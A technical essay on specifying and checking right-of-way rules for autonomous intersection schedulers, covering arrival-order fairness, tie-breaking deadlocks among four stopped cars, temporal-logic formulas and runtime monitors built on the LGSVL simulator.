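*Fair and Safe* (Shi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers often treat arrival order as a stand-in for fairness. *Platoon Forming Algorithms for Intelligent Street Intersections* (2019) measures how closely cars follow arrival order, using the share of cars already present when a car arrives that go before it. Strict arrival order scores 100%. In the paper's simulations, a policy that forms large groups of cars had low average delay and a lower score, though still above 75%.

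That measure counts every car in the system, including those in queues, so it assumes another definition of arrival. Many designs count a car as arrived when it enters a control zone, which may extend a hundred metres or more from the junction. If three cars from a busy road enter the zone just before one from a quiet road, the fourth car must wait for all three. *A Decentralized Optimal Control Framework for Connected Automated Vehicles at Urban Intersections* (2018) gives this example and a similar one in which the last car has a shorter approach road and reaches the junction before its turn. At a stop sign, where only the front car on each road counts as having arrived, the car from the quiet road would wait for at most one of the three.

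### What it costs

If only one car may be in the junction at a time and every crossing takes equally long, letting cars enter in order of arrival doesn't increase the average wait. Three waiting cars that need 4.4 seconds each will be through after 4.4, 8.8 and 13.2 seconds, and their order only changes which car gets which time. If crossing times differ, sending the quick right turns first can shorten the average wait.

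Requiring cars to enter in order of arrival can cause unnecessary delay when some of them could share the junction. Suppose that cars 1 and 3 can cross together, that car 2's path conflicts with both, and that each passage takes 1.5 seconds. In the order 1, 2, 3, the last car is through after 4.5 seconds. If 1 and 3 go together, followed by 2, all three are through after 3 seconds. No car is delayed by this change, but p3 forbids it. *Comparison of Cooperative Driving Strategies for CAVs at Signal-Free Intersections* (2020) uses such a three-car case to show why the best order often differs from the order of arrival. It also finds that in extreme traffic, improving efficiency can disadvantage some drivers.

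Grouping cars also saves time. Where cars cross at speed, one car can follow another from the same road more closely than it can cross behind a car from the side. *Cyclic Modulation Control of Multi-Conflict Connected Automated Traffic* (2026) gives the average gap as α·τc + (1 − α)·τf, where τc is the gap between crossing cars, τf is the gap between following cars, and α is the share of crossings among all the gaps. If two roads take turns sending groups of N cars, α is 1/N. For example, if τc is 3 seconds and τf is 1.5 seconds, the average gap is 3 seconds when single cars take turns and about 1.9 seconds when groups of four do, which raises capacity from 1,200 to 1,920 vehicles an hour. The average delay grows in proportion to N, because cars wait while their group assembles.

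This saving probably doesn't apply at an all-way stop. In the field measurements given earlier, cars left one road on its own every 3.86 seconds, while they left two busy roads at right angles every 2.94 seconds, counting both roads together. Taking turns is faster at such a stop because each car must halt at the line and so can't closely follow the one ahead.

Ghori, Adil and colleagues (2025), in *Intervention Strategies for Fairness and Efficiency at Autonomous Single-Intersection Traffic Flows*, measured what it costs to keep closer to arrival order. They simulated two one-way roads that cross at right angles, with cars as points that go straight on at up to 15 metres per second. Inside a circular control zone, a central program chose every car's acceleration. In half of the simulations it also had to pay a penalty for each pair of cars that crossed out of order. With a zone of 80 metres'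 radius, the total delay of all cars was as follows:

| Cars per second on each road | Order free (s) | Reversals penalised (s) | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 74.4 | 77.8 | 4.6% |
| 0.7 | 164.0 | 175.0 | 6.7% |
| 0.9 | 305.0 | 328.5 | 7.7% |

In the densest traffic, the penalty cut the number of cars that crossed out of turn only by about half, from 572 to 261. Strict order would presumably add more delay. A 40-metre planning zone was enough without the penalty, but with it the zone had to be at least about 60 metres. The delays are tiny either way. Roughly 6,000 cars pass in a simulated hour at the highest density, so each loses about a twentieth of a second, and none has to stop at a sign.

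Shi and his co-authors report a much larger difference, but order explains at most part of it. They compared an all-way stop with a central program that, many times a second, gives one vehicle the right to follow its planned path. The program chooses mainly by how long each vehicle has waited and how much control it has recently had. In heavy, very uneven traffic, the program let through 3,480 vehicles an hour, compared with 1,440 at the all-way stop. It also scored higher on Jain's index (0.98 against 0.93), which is 1 when all vehicles have had control equally often. But the all-way stop makes every car halt, which reduces capacity whatever the order, and the index measures how evenly control is shared, which the program was built to equalize. The simulated cars could also accelerate at 15 m/s², several times what an ordinary car can manage.

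Even a first-come-first-served policy can cause less delay than traffic lights. *Automated Intersection Control* (Fajardo, Au and colleagues, 2011) compared first-come-first-served reservations with fixed-time signals optimised with standard engineering software. In the heaviest balanced traffic, the average delay was 9.11 seconds with the signals and between 0.67 and 4.51 seconds with reservations, depending on how much space and time the manager left around each car. Delay therefore depended heavily on the safety margins, which matters when assessing claims that abandoning arrival order saves a few per cent.

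Studies differ on whether some drivers wait longer when a scheduler abandons arrival order. *Analyzing Traffic Delay at Unmanaged Intersections* (2018) finds a smaller average delay with a flexible order, but some vehicles may wait longer than they would have in order of arrival. In light traffic, the two orders and their delays are nearly the same. In *Traffic Control in a Mixed Autonomy Scenario at Urban Intersections* (2021), an optimised order reduced both the average delay and the longest delay of any vehicle. Both results are possible. An order that gets more cars through also keeps queues shorter, so in heavy traffic a car that loses its turn can still get through sooner than it would have in order of arrival.

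## Stating who goes first when vehicles arrive together

Li and Wang write the tie rule, p2, as follows:

∀j.en. ∀j.en′. ∀a. ∀a′. □[(a@j.en ∧ a′@j.en′ ∧ a.wt = a′.wt ∧ j.en right-of j.en′) → ((N a′@j.en′) U a@j)]

Two of the formula's conditions differ from those of p3. The waiting times must be equal, and a's entrance must be to the right of the entrance of a′, written "j.en right-of j.en′". In that case a goes first, and a′ must stay at its entrance up to and including the state in which a enters. Like p1 and p3, the formula needs to be repaired by leaving the entrance point out of the junction.

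p2 gives a clear order when two cars on neighbouring roads tie, and when three cars tie at a junction of four roads. Of the three, the car with an empty road on its right goes first, followed by the car on its left, and then the car to the left of that one. If four cars tie, no road is empty and p2 is impossible to satisfy.

### Which vehicle is on the right

A monitor can't look out of the windscreen, so someone has to define "on the right" in terms of the map. Li and Wang do it through the turns that lead to a shared exit. One entrance is to the right of another if drivers from both can reach the same exit, and either

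- the first driver turns right to get there and the second goes straight, or
- the first driver goes straight and the second turns left.

A northbound car enters from the south, and a westbound car enters from the east. The northbound car reaches the northern exit by going straight, and the westbound car reaches it by turning right, so the east entrance is to the right of the south entrance. The second condition gives the same result for the western exit.

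This definition is based on the turns the map allows, regardless of which ones the cars are about to make. Even if both cars turn right and their paths never meet, p2 requires the northbound car to wait.

Karimi and Duggirala instead compare the directions in which two roads lead into the junction, seen from above. Another road is on the right if its direction is more than 30 and less than 150 degrees counterclockwise from the driver's own. The angle is 90 degrees for the northbound and westbound cars. The other road is in front from 150 to 210 degrees, and on the left between 210 and 330. A road within 30 degrees of the driver's own direction counts as the same street, such as a second lane alongside.

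American design guidance recommends that roads meet at 75 degrees or more, but Karimi and Duggirala set the lower limit at 30 degrees because they found a junction in Sacramento where two roads are only 40 degrees apart. A driver coming from the south at that junction has two roads on the right, at 50 and 140 degrees.

The two definitions agree for four roads at right angles and for a T-junction, but they can differ at other junctions. Suppose three roads meet at equal angles and the map labels every path through the junction as a left or a right turn. No path is straight, so no entrance is to the right of any other by Li and Wang's definition, and p2 never applies. Under the definition based on angles, each road is to the right of one of the others, so each of three tied cars has another on its right. The definitions can also differ when turns are banned. If the westbound car may not turn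 right and the northbound car may not turn left, they have no exit in common, so p2 doesn't apply to them under Li and Wang's definition even though their paths cross.

An earlier definition by Bozga and Sifakis is even narrower. It requires a straight line from one entrance and an exact quarter-circle from the other, both ending at the same exit, so it fits only roads that cross at 90 degrees. The angle definition works best for irregular junctions. Four entrances make only six pairs, so a tester can also check the result by eye.

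### Two vehicles facing each other

Neither definition places opposite cars on each other's right, so p2 has no effect on them. American law can have the same gap in its right-hand rule. According to Denning's *Who Has the Right of Way?*, a guide to North Carolina law, the right-hand rule doesn't apply to vehicles from opposite directions, following a 1960 court decision. Under a separate rule that fills the gap, a driver turning left must yield to an oncoming car that goes straight or turns right.

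Bozga and Sifakis also have separate rules for cars that arrive at the same time from opposite directions. A car going straight has priority over one that turns, and a right turn has priority over a left turn. But their formulas require only that the car with priority eventually enters, not that the other car waits. If the left-turning car cuts across first, and the oncoming car brakes and enters a few seconds later, the run still passes.

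A tester can easily write a stricter version by adapting Li and Wang's rule for green lights, which requires the left-turning car to stay at its entrance until the oncoming car is in the junction. The tester only has to replace the green light with the condition that the two cars arrived together. Without that condition, the rule would be too strict, because a driver who had to yield to every oncoming car could wait indefinitely to turn left at a busy four-way stop, as a traffic-safety columnist points out in Kitsap Daily News' *Make sure to have plenty of patience at 4-way stops* (2025).

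Even the version limited to ties can leave three cars waiting for each other in a circle. Suppose cars tie at the south, east and north entrances, and the west is empty. By p2, the north car goes first, then the east car, then the south car. But if the north car is turning left and the south car is going straight, the north car has to wait for the south car, which has to wait for the east car, which has to wait for the north car. Bozga and Sifakis's rule for straight and turning cars applies only if neither car has another on its right. Adding the same condition to the stricter rule would let the north car go first again, since the south car has the east car on its right.

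### Why four tied vehicles always break the rule

Manitoba Public Insurance applies its tie rule to "two or more vehicles". When four arrive together, each has another on its right. Li and Wang note that the priorities then form a circle, so four cars obeying them would deadlock. Their formula is even stricter, because the cars also violate it by standing still.

To prove this, number the cars 1 to 4 so that each car has the next one on its right, and car 4 has car 1 on its right. In some state, all four are at their entrances with equal waiting times. From then on, p2 requires for each car that the car on its right eventually enters and that the car itself is still at its entrance when that happens.

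Suppose first that at least one car enters. Take the earliest state in which any car is in the junction, and suppose car 1 is in it. Car 2 has not entered before this state, so it enters now, later or never. If it never enters, p2 fails. If it does enter, p2 requires car 1 to still be at its entrance in this state, but car 1 is already in the junction, so p2 also fails. The same argument works for any other car in place of car 1.

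Now suppose that no car ever enters the junction. Then "car 1 stays at its entrance until car 2 is in the junction" is false, because "until" requires car 2 to enter eventually. So p2 fails in every possible run.

Therefore, no scheduler can pass p2 when all four cars tie. LGSVL's scheduler, which breaks ties by the order in which the simulator created the vehicles, failed p2 in Li and Wang's four-car ties.

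*STCLocker* (2025), a method for testing whether several self-driving cars block one another, describes such situations with a *wait-for graph*. The graph has a point for each vehicle and an arrow from each vehicle to any vehicle it is waiting for. A deadlock is a closed loop of arrows, such as 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 1 in the four-car tie. A loop at a single moment is enough under this definition, so a scheduler that lets the cars stand for two seconds and then picks one has still had a deadlock. A tester who cares only about permanent standstills has to add a time limit.

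### Changing "next" or "until"

The tie rule in Bozga and Sifakis's paper of 2021 is the same as p2 except that it has no "next":

(c@j.en ∧ c′@j.en′ ∧ c.wt = c′.wt ∧ j.en right-of j.en′) → (c′@j.en′ U c@j)

Without the "next", the rule holds if both cars enter in the same state. In a four-car tie, every car has another on its right and may not enter before it, so the four can satisfy the rule only by entering together.

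The same paper contains a driving rule that would produce this behaviour. A car at an entrance may go if no other car at an entrance has waited longer. When cars tie, none has waited longer than the others, so all may go. Two tied cars on crossing paths would enter the junction together, and the check of the tie rule would still pass.

Entering together isn't always dangerous. *Replacing the Stop Sign* (VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone, 2008) describes a system in which four cars may all turn right at once. Whether to keep the "next" depends on which version of the one-vehicle rule the tester uses. If p1 is also in force, it catches every joint entry, so the "next" adds no protection. If vehicles may share the junction on separate paths, it's better to leave the "next" out, because the path-based rule already catches the dangerous joint entries and keeping the "next" would make p2 fail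 the harmless ones.

The other possible change is to replace "until" with *weak until*, written W, which doesn't require the second event. "P W Q" is true if "P until Q" is true or if P holds forever. With W, a car that waits for a broken-down vehicle on its right no longer breaks the tie rule, but four tied cars that never move don't break it either.

The four-car tie comes out as follows under each version:

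| Version of the tie rule | One car enters before the rest | All four enter in the same state | Nobody ever enters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p2 | fail | fail | fail |
| p2 without "next" (Bozga and Sifakis) | fail | pass | fail |
| p2 with weak "until" | fail | fail | pass |

In every version, the one sensible outcome, in which one car goes and the others follow, is a failure.

Karimi and Duggirala's tie rule, like their arrival-order rule, has no liveness requirement, so it behaves like the version with the weak "until". They use the same rules to control cars, so in a four-car tie their controller would hold all four at the line forever without violating any rule. The same would happen in a three-car tie where three roads meet at roughly equal angles.

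The weak version is closer to traffic law in one respect. *Four Way Stops*, from the Harford County Sheriff's Office, explains that Maryland law tells drivers to whom they must yield but doesn't give anyone the right of way. One driver's duty to yield therefore doesn't guarantee that the other driver will go.

### How close is "together"

Under Li and Wang's formula, two cars tie only if their waiting times are exactly equal. If the simulator updates waiting times only once per state, two cars tie when they stop between the same two consecutive states. At ten states per second, that means they stop within a tenth of a second of each other. If the simulator stores the exact time each car stopped, two cars will almost never tie unless the tester arranges it.

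Courts define a tie more loosely. Denning cites a 1971 decision that right of way in North Carolina isn't a matter of "a fraction of a second". Under that decision, two vehicles arrive at approximately the same time if the driver on the left, considering the distances, speeds and other circumstances, should reasonably fear a collision unless the other vehicle passes first. This test is hard to apply to cars that have already stopped. A car starting from rest needs about 4 seconds to clear the junction, so a driver might fear a collision with a car that stopped two or three seconds earlier or later, even though that wouldn't normally count as a tie at a stop sign. A tester needs to know the largest time gap that counts as a tie, and the law doesn't specify one.

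The obvious way to define a tie is to set a tolerance, say half a second, and count two cars as tied if their waiting times differ by at most that much. The arrival-order rule must then apply only to larger differences. Otherwise it contradicts the right-of-way rule whenever the car on the left stops first but within the tolerance.

Even with both changes there is a problem. Suppose that three cars stop at these times, and that each is at the entrance to the right of the one before:

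- A stops at 0 seconds.
- B, on the right of A, stops at 0.4 seconds.
- C, on the right of B, stops at 0.8 seconds.

Cars A and B arrive 0.4 seconds apart, so they tie, and B goes before A. B and C also tie, and C goes before B. But A and C arrive 0.8 seconds apart, which exceeds the tolerance, so A goes before C by order of arrival. A waits for B, B for C, and C for A, so the three cars deadlock even though the fourth road is empty and no two of them stopped at exactly the same time.

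This would happen far more often than a four-way tie. If four cars each stop at a random moment within the same minute, as in the earlier estimate, three of them form such a loop about once in 7,200 times.

If cars tie whenever their arrival times are within a set tolerance, A can tie with B and B with C without A tying with C. Karimi and Duggirala avoid this by dividing time into steps of fixed length and giving each arrival the number of its step, so that cars with the same number tie. They reason that people can't perceive very small differences in time, and they let the user choose the step length.

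With half-second steps, A and B both stop in the first step and C stops in the second. B goes first because it is on A's right, then A, then C. In general, all the cars in a loop must have arrived in the same step. Each car waits for one that arrived in the same step or an earlier one, so if any of them had arrived in an earlier step than the car waiting for it, the loop could not lead back to its starting step. Only the tie rule applies to cars that arrived in the same step, and at a junction of four roads it forms a loop only if there is a car on every road. In the random traffic above, that happens about once in 1.7 million times.

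Half-second steps can separate cars that stop almost together. Cars that stop at 0.49 and 0.51 seconds don't tie, even though cars that stop at 0.51 and 0.99 seconds do. Two cars that stop a tenth of a second apart fall into different steps one time in five. The scheduler could instead open a step whenever a car stops and no step is open. Steps would then not depend on the clock, but two cars that stop just before and just after a step ends still wouldn't tie.

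Some such edge is unavoidable, because if every pair of close arrivals counts as a tie and ties carry over from one pair to the next, a long enough chain makes the first car tie with one that stopped many seconds later. Fixed steps are the better choice for a scheduler, since an arbitrary decision between two cars that stopped 20 milliseconds apart does far less harm than a deadlock. The monitor has to use the same steps as the scheduler, or it will report failures that are only differences in how the two define a tie.

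### Breaking the circle

With steps of fixed length, the only remaining case is a true tie among all four cars. One car must then go first despite the car on its right, and the tie rule settles the rest of the order. If the south car goes first, the west car no longer has anyone on its right and follows, then the north car, then the east car. Only the east car loses its priority, over the south car on its left.

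One broken priority out of four is therefore the minimum. A scheduler that went around the intersection in the other direction, in the order south, east, north, west, would break three. Counting broken priorities lets a tester distinguish a reasonable tie-break from a scheduler that ignores the right-hand rule.

There are several ways to choose the first car:

| Method | Can road users predict the result? | Is it fair? |
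| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed entrance, such as always the north | Yes, if they know the rule | No, the same road always wins |
| Entrance that changes after each four-way tie | Only with a record of earlier ties | Yes, over many ties |
| Lot | No | Yes, on average |
| Lowest vehicle number | Only if the cars exchange numbers | No, the same cars always win |
| Negotiation | Only as it happens | Depends on who gives way |

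Drawing lots is popular in research on cars without a central scheduler. In *A-DRIVE* (2022), a method for getting connected cars out of deadlocks, cars waiting for one another before the stop line draw random numbers. If cars have blocked each other further in, those inside the junction get priority instead, because at least one of them has to leave before any other car can move.

*Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* (2019) breaks ties at random without having the cars exchange numbers. When every car has stopped and all predict correctly that none will move, a car that considers itself first in line sets off with probability 0.25. From the next time step, any car that has noticed the deadlock may also set off with that probability. If all four try in the same step, there is about a 42% chance that exactly one sets off, a 32% chance that none does, and a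 26% chance that two or more do, so the cars also need a way to stop again. A central scheduler can avoid this problem by picking one car at random.

The same paper justifies the use of chance with a result from computing that deterministic choices alone can't rule out such a standstill. This holds only when the cars all follow the same rule and have nothing to tell them apart. If each car has its own number, a fixed rule is enough. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues use the Vehicle Identification Number, the serial number that every car has. Their cars broadcast claims to the junction, and when two stopped cars have conflicting claims, the one on the right has priority. If neither is on the right, priority goes to a car that isn't turning, and if that doesn't settle it, to the car with the lower number. The number also decides who goes first when four cars each have another on their right.

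These rules have two weaknesses as a model for a stop-sign scheduler. They ignore which of the stopped cars came first, so a later car can go ahead of one already waiting on its left. The preference for cars going straight can also create the three-car circle described above, in which the north car turns left. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues mention only the circle of four, so an implementation would have to apply the lowest-number rule to mixed circles as well.

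Negotiation between machines can itself lead to a deadlock. In *Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems* (2019), a car may enter only after every other car concerned has granted it permission, and each car can grant only one request at a time. If two cars ask at once, each may be waiting for a grant that the other can't give. The paper lists the four conditions that a deadlock needs:

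1. Only one user can have the resource at a time (mutual exclusion).
2. Users keep what they already have while they wait for more.
3. Nobody can take it away from them.
4. They wait for one another in a circle.

Removing any one of these conditions prevents the deadlock. Mutual exclusion has to stay because it prevents collisions, so the paper removes the circular wait by making the car with the newest request back off for a set time. But identifying the newest request again depends on who came first, and two requests with the same time need a further tie-break, such as a number.

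For a central scheduler, always giving priority to the same entrance seems the best choice, because a tester can work out in advance which car should go first and check that it did. If the scheduler draws lots instead, the tester can only check that one of the four cars went, unless the scheduler records its draws. A fixed entrance is unfair, but four-way ties are so rare in ordinary traffic that no road would gain much from the priority. Where ties are common, for example where traffic lights upstream release cars in step, the entrance with priority should change from one tie to the next.

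### What traffic law says about four-way ties

The law mostly leaves the choice to the drivers. WMST's *The Staredown*, an advice article for drivers, finds no traffic law in Washington State for four cars that arrive at once. According to the article, drivers in practice make eye contact until the most assertive one inches forward. Harford County's sheriff also recommends eye contact, patience and courtesy for four-way stops in general.

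Washington law requires drivers to yield to any vehicle already in the intersection, and the Kitsap Daily News column explains that this holds even if that vehicle should have waited. If the first car to go broke the right-hand rule, the others must still let it through, and can then take turns as usual. p2 has no such provision, so a run fails at the first wrongful entry, however well the cars behave afterward.

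Germany rarely uses all-way stops, but at a junction without signs the car from the right goes first, so four cars can block one another in the same way. German driving schools teach a procedure for this. According to 123fahrschule's *Lernbuch Lektion 5 Grundregel Vorfahrt und Verkehrsregelungen* (2023), one driver must give up priority and make a clear hand signal to the car on the left, which can then go because it was waiting only for that driver. The procedure doesn't specify which driver should give way, and if two do so at once, two cars on opposite roads may start together.

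Austria's Supreme Court goes further. In a line of decisions that began with OGH (1977), it has held that once two vehicles have both stopped, neither has priority. The statute's right-hand rule applies only to vehicles that are still moving, and no other provision determines who may start first. The drivers have to communicate, and if neither does, they share the blame for a collision equally. On this reading p2 would have no basis in law, since it applies only to stationary vehicles. North Carolina takes the opposite view, and Denning applies the right-hand rule to a four-way stop.

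None of this gives a scheduler's designer a rule to copy, but no handbook or statute mentioned here forbids breaking ties by a fixed order, by drawing lots or by vehicle number. Human methods such as eye contact are of little use to a central scheduler, though they matter to a car that meets human drivers.

### The property to add

A tester can now repair p2 in two steps. First, suspend it while all four cars tie, and use the weak "until":

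(a@j.en ∧ a′@j.en′ ∧ a.wt = a′.wt ∧ j.en right-of j.en′ ∧ ¬ circle) → ((N a′@j.en′) W a@j)

"Circle" is true in any state where a and a′ belong to a closed loop of tied vehicles, each waiting for the one on its right. Waiting times can be defined as equal when vehicles arrive in the same time step, as long as the arrival-order rule uses the same steps. The "always" in front of the formula means that the rule applies again as soon as one car has gone, so the other three must follow in the correct order.

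Second, add the requirement that the weak "until" gave up:

∀a. ∀j.en. □[a@j.en → ◇ a@j]

The liveness property described at the beginning requires every vehicle at an entrance to eventually be in the junction. Four cars that stand still forever violate it. So does a scheduler that keeps a single car waiting forever at an empty junction, yet that scheduler would pass p1, p2 and p3, because the junction stays empty and the two ordering rules apply only to pairs of vehicles. *Safe and Efficient Intersection Control of Connected and Autonomous Intersection Traffic* (2018), for example, proves a property of this kind for a complete protocol.

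Checking this property on a recording requires a deadline. By the earlier estimate, the last car at a junction of four roads that lets one car through at a time should wait less than 18 seconds at its line, so a 30-second deadline leaves room for slow starts. Pedestrians or a breakdown would require a longer deadline.

A second, weaker property requires that whenever the junction is empty and at least one vehicle is at an entrance, *some* vehicle enters within a few seconds, perhaps 5. Checking both properties helps to find the cause of a failure. A deadlock violates both, but if the scheduler keeps letting cars in and always passes over the same one, only the property for individual vehicles fails. The shorter deadline also reveals a standstill long before the 30-second deadline for individual vehicles.

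## Building a monitor that checks the rules on a simulation run

A monitor is a program that checks whether a simulation run followed a rule. Li, Wang and three co-authors built one as part of RvADS, a set of tools around the LGSVL simulator. A scenario generator sets up the traffic, the simulator runs it, and the monitor returns "pass", "fail" or "not applicable" for each rule.

### From coordinates to lane positions

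The simulator exports each vehicle's coordinates, speed and orientation at regular intervals. The original LGSVL had no planned routes to export because its controller picked a direction at random as a car approached a junction. Li and Wang changed the controller so that each car follows a set itinerary. An adapter program converts the exported coordinates into a distance along a piece of lane in the graph described earlier.

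A car's coordinates don't always determine which piece of lane it is on. The left, right and straight paths from the same entrance overlap for the first metre or two, so the car's itinerary is needed to tell which one it is following. p1 and p3 give the same result for any of the three, because all of them are in the junction, but a rule about conflicting paths needs the correct one.

### Replacing "every vehicle" with actual cars

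The monitor next writes out each rule once for every combination of vehicles and entrances. p1 has two vehicle variables, so four cars give 4 × 4 = 16 instances. p2 and p3 also have two entrance variables, so with four entrances each rule has 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 instances.

It then removes whatever can be decided from the map alone. Stop signs, traffic lights and entrances don't move, so the monitor can evaluate any condition that concerns only them before it reads the run. In p2, the condition "j.en right-of j.en′" is true for only 4 of the 16 pairs of entrances. It is false for the other 12 pairs, which account for 192 instances of the rule. The rule holds automatically in those instances, so the monitor can drop them.

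Many of the remaining instances can never apply either. Some pair a car with itself, and others require a car to be at an entrance that its route doesn't use. With one car on each road, the numbers are as follows:

| Rule | Instances written out | Left after the map check | Able to apply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p1 | 16 | 16 | 12 (six pairs, each in both orders) |
| p2 | 256 | 64 | 4 |
| p3 | 256 | 256 | 12 |

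The number of instances grows with the square of the number of vehicles. Twenty vehicles would give 6,400 instances of p3, so a monitor for heavier traffic should write out instances only for vehicles near the junction.

### Turning a rule into a state machine

Li and Wang check the resulting formula with a *finite state machine*, which is always in one of a fixed number of modes. A table gives its next mode for every possible input. (Computer scientists call the modes "states", but here that word refers to the states of a run.) Each input lists the conditions that are true in one state of the run, such as "A is in the junction".

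LTL3 Tools, the free software that Li and Wang use for this step, produces the machine automatically. It follows a method by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*. LTL is linear temporal logic, the logic of "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". After each state of the run, the machine gives one of three answers:

- *True*, if every possible continuation of the run satisfies the formula.
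- *False*, if no possible continuation satisfies it.
- *Inconclusive*, if some continuations satisfy it and others don't.

To build the monitor, the software constructs one automaton that accepts all infinite runs satisfying the formula and another that accepts all infinite runs violating it. It checks whether each state of both automata has a continuation that would be accepted. The monitor outputs false if the run so far has no continuation that the first automaton accepts, and true if it has none that the second accepts. The software then combines the two automata and reduces the result to the smallest machine that gives the same outputs.

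In the worst case, the size of the machine grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. But when Bauer and his co-authors tried the method on a widely used collection of specification patterns, almost all the machines had fewer than 100 modes and transitions.

For a single pair of cars, the machines are tiny. The one for p1 needs two modes, "no violation" and "failed". The one for p3 needs three:

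- *Idle*. It switches to "waiting" when both cars are at their entrances and one has waited less than the other.
- *Waiting*. In every following state, the later car must still be at its entrance, or the machine switches to "failed". If the later car is there and the earlier one is in the junction, the machine returns to "idle".
- *Failed*. It stays in this mode for the rest of the run.

### Six states by hand

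The table shows a run with one state per second, in which car A stops two seconds before car B. Both machines use the repaired definition of the junction, which excludes the entrance point.

| State | Car A | Car B | Machine for p1 | Machine for p3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | at its entrance, waiting 1 s | 3 m before its entrance | no violation | idle |
| 1 | at its entrance, waiting 2 s | at its entrance, waiting 0 s | no violation | waiting |
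| 2 | in the junction | at its entrance, waiting 1 s | no violation | idle |
| 3 | in the junction | at its entrance, waiting 2 s | no violation | idle |
| 4 | in the junction | in the junction | failed | idle |
| 5 | beyond the junction | in the junction | failed | idle |

In state 1, both cars are at their entrances and B has waited less, so p3 requires B to stay. In state 2, A has entered and B is still at its entrance, which satisfies p3. In state 4, B enters while A is still inside, so p1 fails.

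Suppose instead that B enters in state 2 while A stays at its line until B has left. The machine for p3 then goes from "waiting" to "failed" in state 2, but p1 holds throughout.

The p1 machine reports the failure in state 4 and doesn't need to read state 5. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026), a paper on checking temporal logic against recordings, points out that a monitor can stop once a forbidden state occurs. RvADS checks runs while the simulator produces them, so a tester could end a failed simulation early.

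A tester can build a machine for each pair of cars or a single machine for the whole rule. For p3, twelve separate machines have 36 modes in total, while a single machine might need up to 4,097, one for each combination of idle and waiting pairs plus "failed". But a single machine can detect contradictions between pairs. When four cars tie, no continuation can satisfy p2, so a single machine for p2 outputs "false" in that state, before any car has moved. Separate machines report a failure only when the first car enters, and never report one if no car does.

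### What a finite run can show

Whether a recording can settle a property depends on the property's form:

| Property | Can a recording confirm it? | Can a recording refute it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two cars are never in the junction together | No | Yes |
| Car A eventually enters | Yes | No |
| Car B stays at its entrance until A enters | Yes | Yes |
| Every waiting vehicle eventually enters | No | No |

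The one-vehicle rule, p1, is an "always" property. Its monitor can output "false" but never "true", because two cars might still meet in the junction after the recording ends. Yet p1 passed in some of Li and Wang's runs, so a pass must mean that the monitor had detected no violation and was still inconclusive at the end.

*The Infinite, in Finite Time* argues that a monitor should treat every recording as the beginning of an infinite run. That is right for a real junction, where traffic keeps coming, but a simulation with four cars ends once the last one has driven away. No car is left to break p1, so a pass shows that the whole run satisfied p1, except possibly between recorded states. Other runs of the same scheduler may still fail.

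A recording can also stop too early. If the run in the table ended at state 1, the machine for p3 would be in its "waiting" mode, but its answer would be "inconclusive", the same as at state 5. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) splits this answer in two. "Presumably false" means that a requirement is still open when the recording ends, and "presumably true" means that none is. The paper introduced the distinction for rules of the form "every request eventually gets a response", which no finite recording can decide. The requirement that every waiting vehicle eventually enters has this form.

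Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026), in *TrafficSignBench*, had the same difficulty with automatic checkers for 34 traffic signs. If a car crashes or gets stuck halfway through a turn, nobody can tell whether it would have obeyed the sign. Their main score therefore counts a run as a success only if the car obeys the sign and reaches its destination. Standard driving programs succeeded in 2.9 to 9.0% of runs. This scoring prevents a car from succeeding by standing still, but it combines rule violations with failures to arrive. For a scheduler, it's better to report the two separately, since going out of turn and getting stuck usually have different causes.

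A deadline lets a monitor decide whether a run meets the waiting requirement. *ProbGuard* (2025) builds small monitors from traffic rules with deadlines, such as moving off within a fixed time after the light turns green, and uses them to estimate how likely a violation is before it happens. A simple monitor for the 30-second deadline suggested earlier would count down from 300, at ten states per second, and report a violation if it reached zero before the car entered.

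### When a rule doesn't apply

Li and Wang's monitor returns "not applicable" if a rule is for another type of junction, such as a traffic-light rule at a stop sign. It returns the same result if the rule's condition never arose, as with the tie rule when no two cars arrived together.

In logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. Without the extra verdict, every run that had no ties would therefore pass p2. If a tester simulates 1,000 runs of the random traffic described at the start, about seven will contain a relevant tie, because two given cars tie about once in 600 runs and p2 concerns four pairs of neighbouring roads. A scheduler that got all seven wrong would still pass 99.3% of the runs.

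Li and Wang's verdict doesn't catch every empty test. Rule p1 applies whenever a car is in the junction, so if four cars arrive a minute apart, it applies and passes however bad the scheduler is. A tester should also count how often one car waited at its entrance while another was in the junction.

For the two ordering rules, a monitor with separate machines can work out its verdict at the end of a run as follows:

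1. If any machine is in its "failed" mode, the verdict is "fail".
2. Otherwise, if any machine is still in its "waiting" mode, the verdict is "unfinished", which Li and Wang don't have.
3. Otherwise, if no machine ever left its "idle" mode, the verdict is "not applicable".
4. In all other cases, the verdict is "pass".

It's easy to see which rules apply with three rules and one junction, but doing so for a whole traffic code is a research problem. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and had a language model match each one to the traffic situations it covers. Without extra training, the model found 96% of the correct matches, but only 19% of the matches it proposed were correct. Their method trains a short prompt for each type of situation, which raised that share to 76% while finding almost as many of the correct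 matches. They also used it in an onboard monitor that checks compliance in real time. About one match in four is still wrong, so it is safer to write the conditions by hand for a scheduler with three rules.

### Rules as a logic program

Karimi and Duggirala write their rules for junctions without signs in about 150 lines of Clingo, a system for *answer set programming*, rather than with temporal operators or state machines. The programmer writes facts and rules, and a solver works out what follows from them. Here the facts are events, such as a vehicle's arrival, turn signal, entry and exit, each with its time step. The solver derives which vehicles must stop, for whom and under which rule. The monitor reports a violation when a vehicle enters the junction although it had to stop at the previous time step.

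In the six-state run, A arrives first by their definition too, so before A enters, this program requires B to stop. Once A is inside, B must stop only if A has reserved a path that B needs. When B enters in state 4, the program reports a violation only if the two paths overlap and A hasn't yet cleared B's path, whereas p1 fails regardless.

The solver needs to run only when a new event occurs, and the monitor deletes a vehicle's events once the vehicle has left, so the amount of work stays limited however long the simulation lasts. With 120 vehicles on the map and the rules controlling the traffic, the simulation ran at about 40 frames per second on a laptop. The program also explains each violation by deriving the rule that was broken and the vehicle that had priority. But like the rules it is built from, the program cannot detect a standstill.

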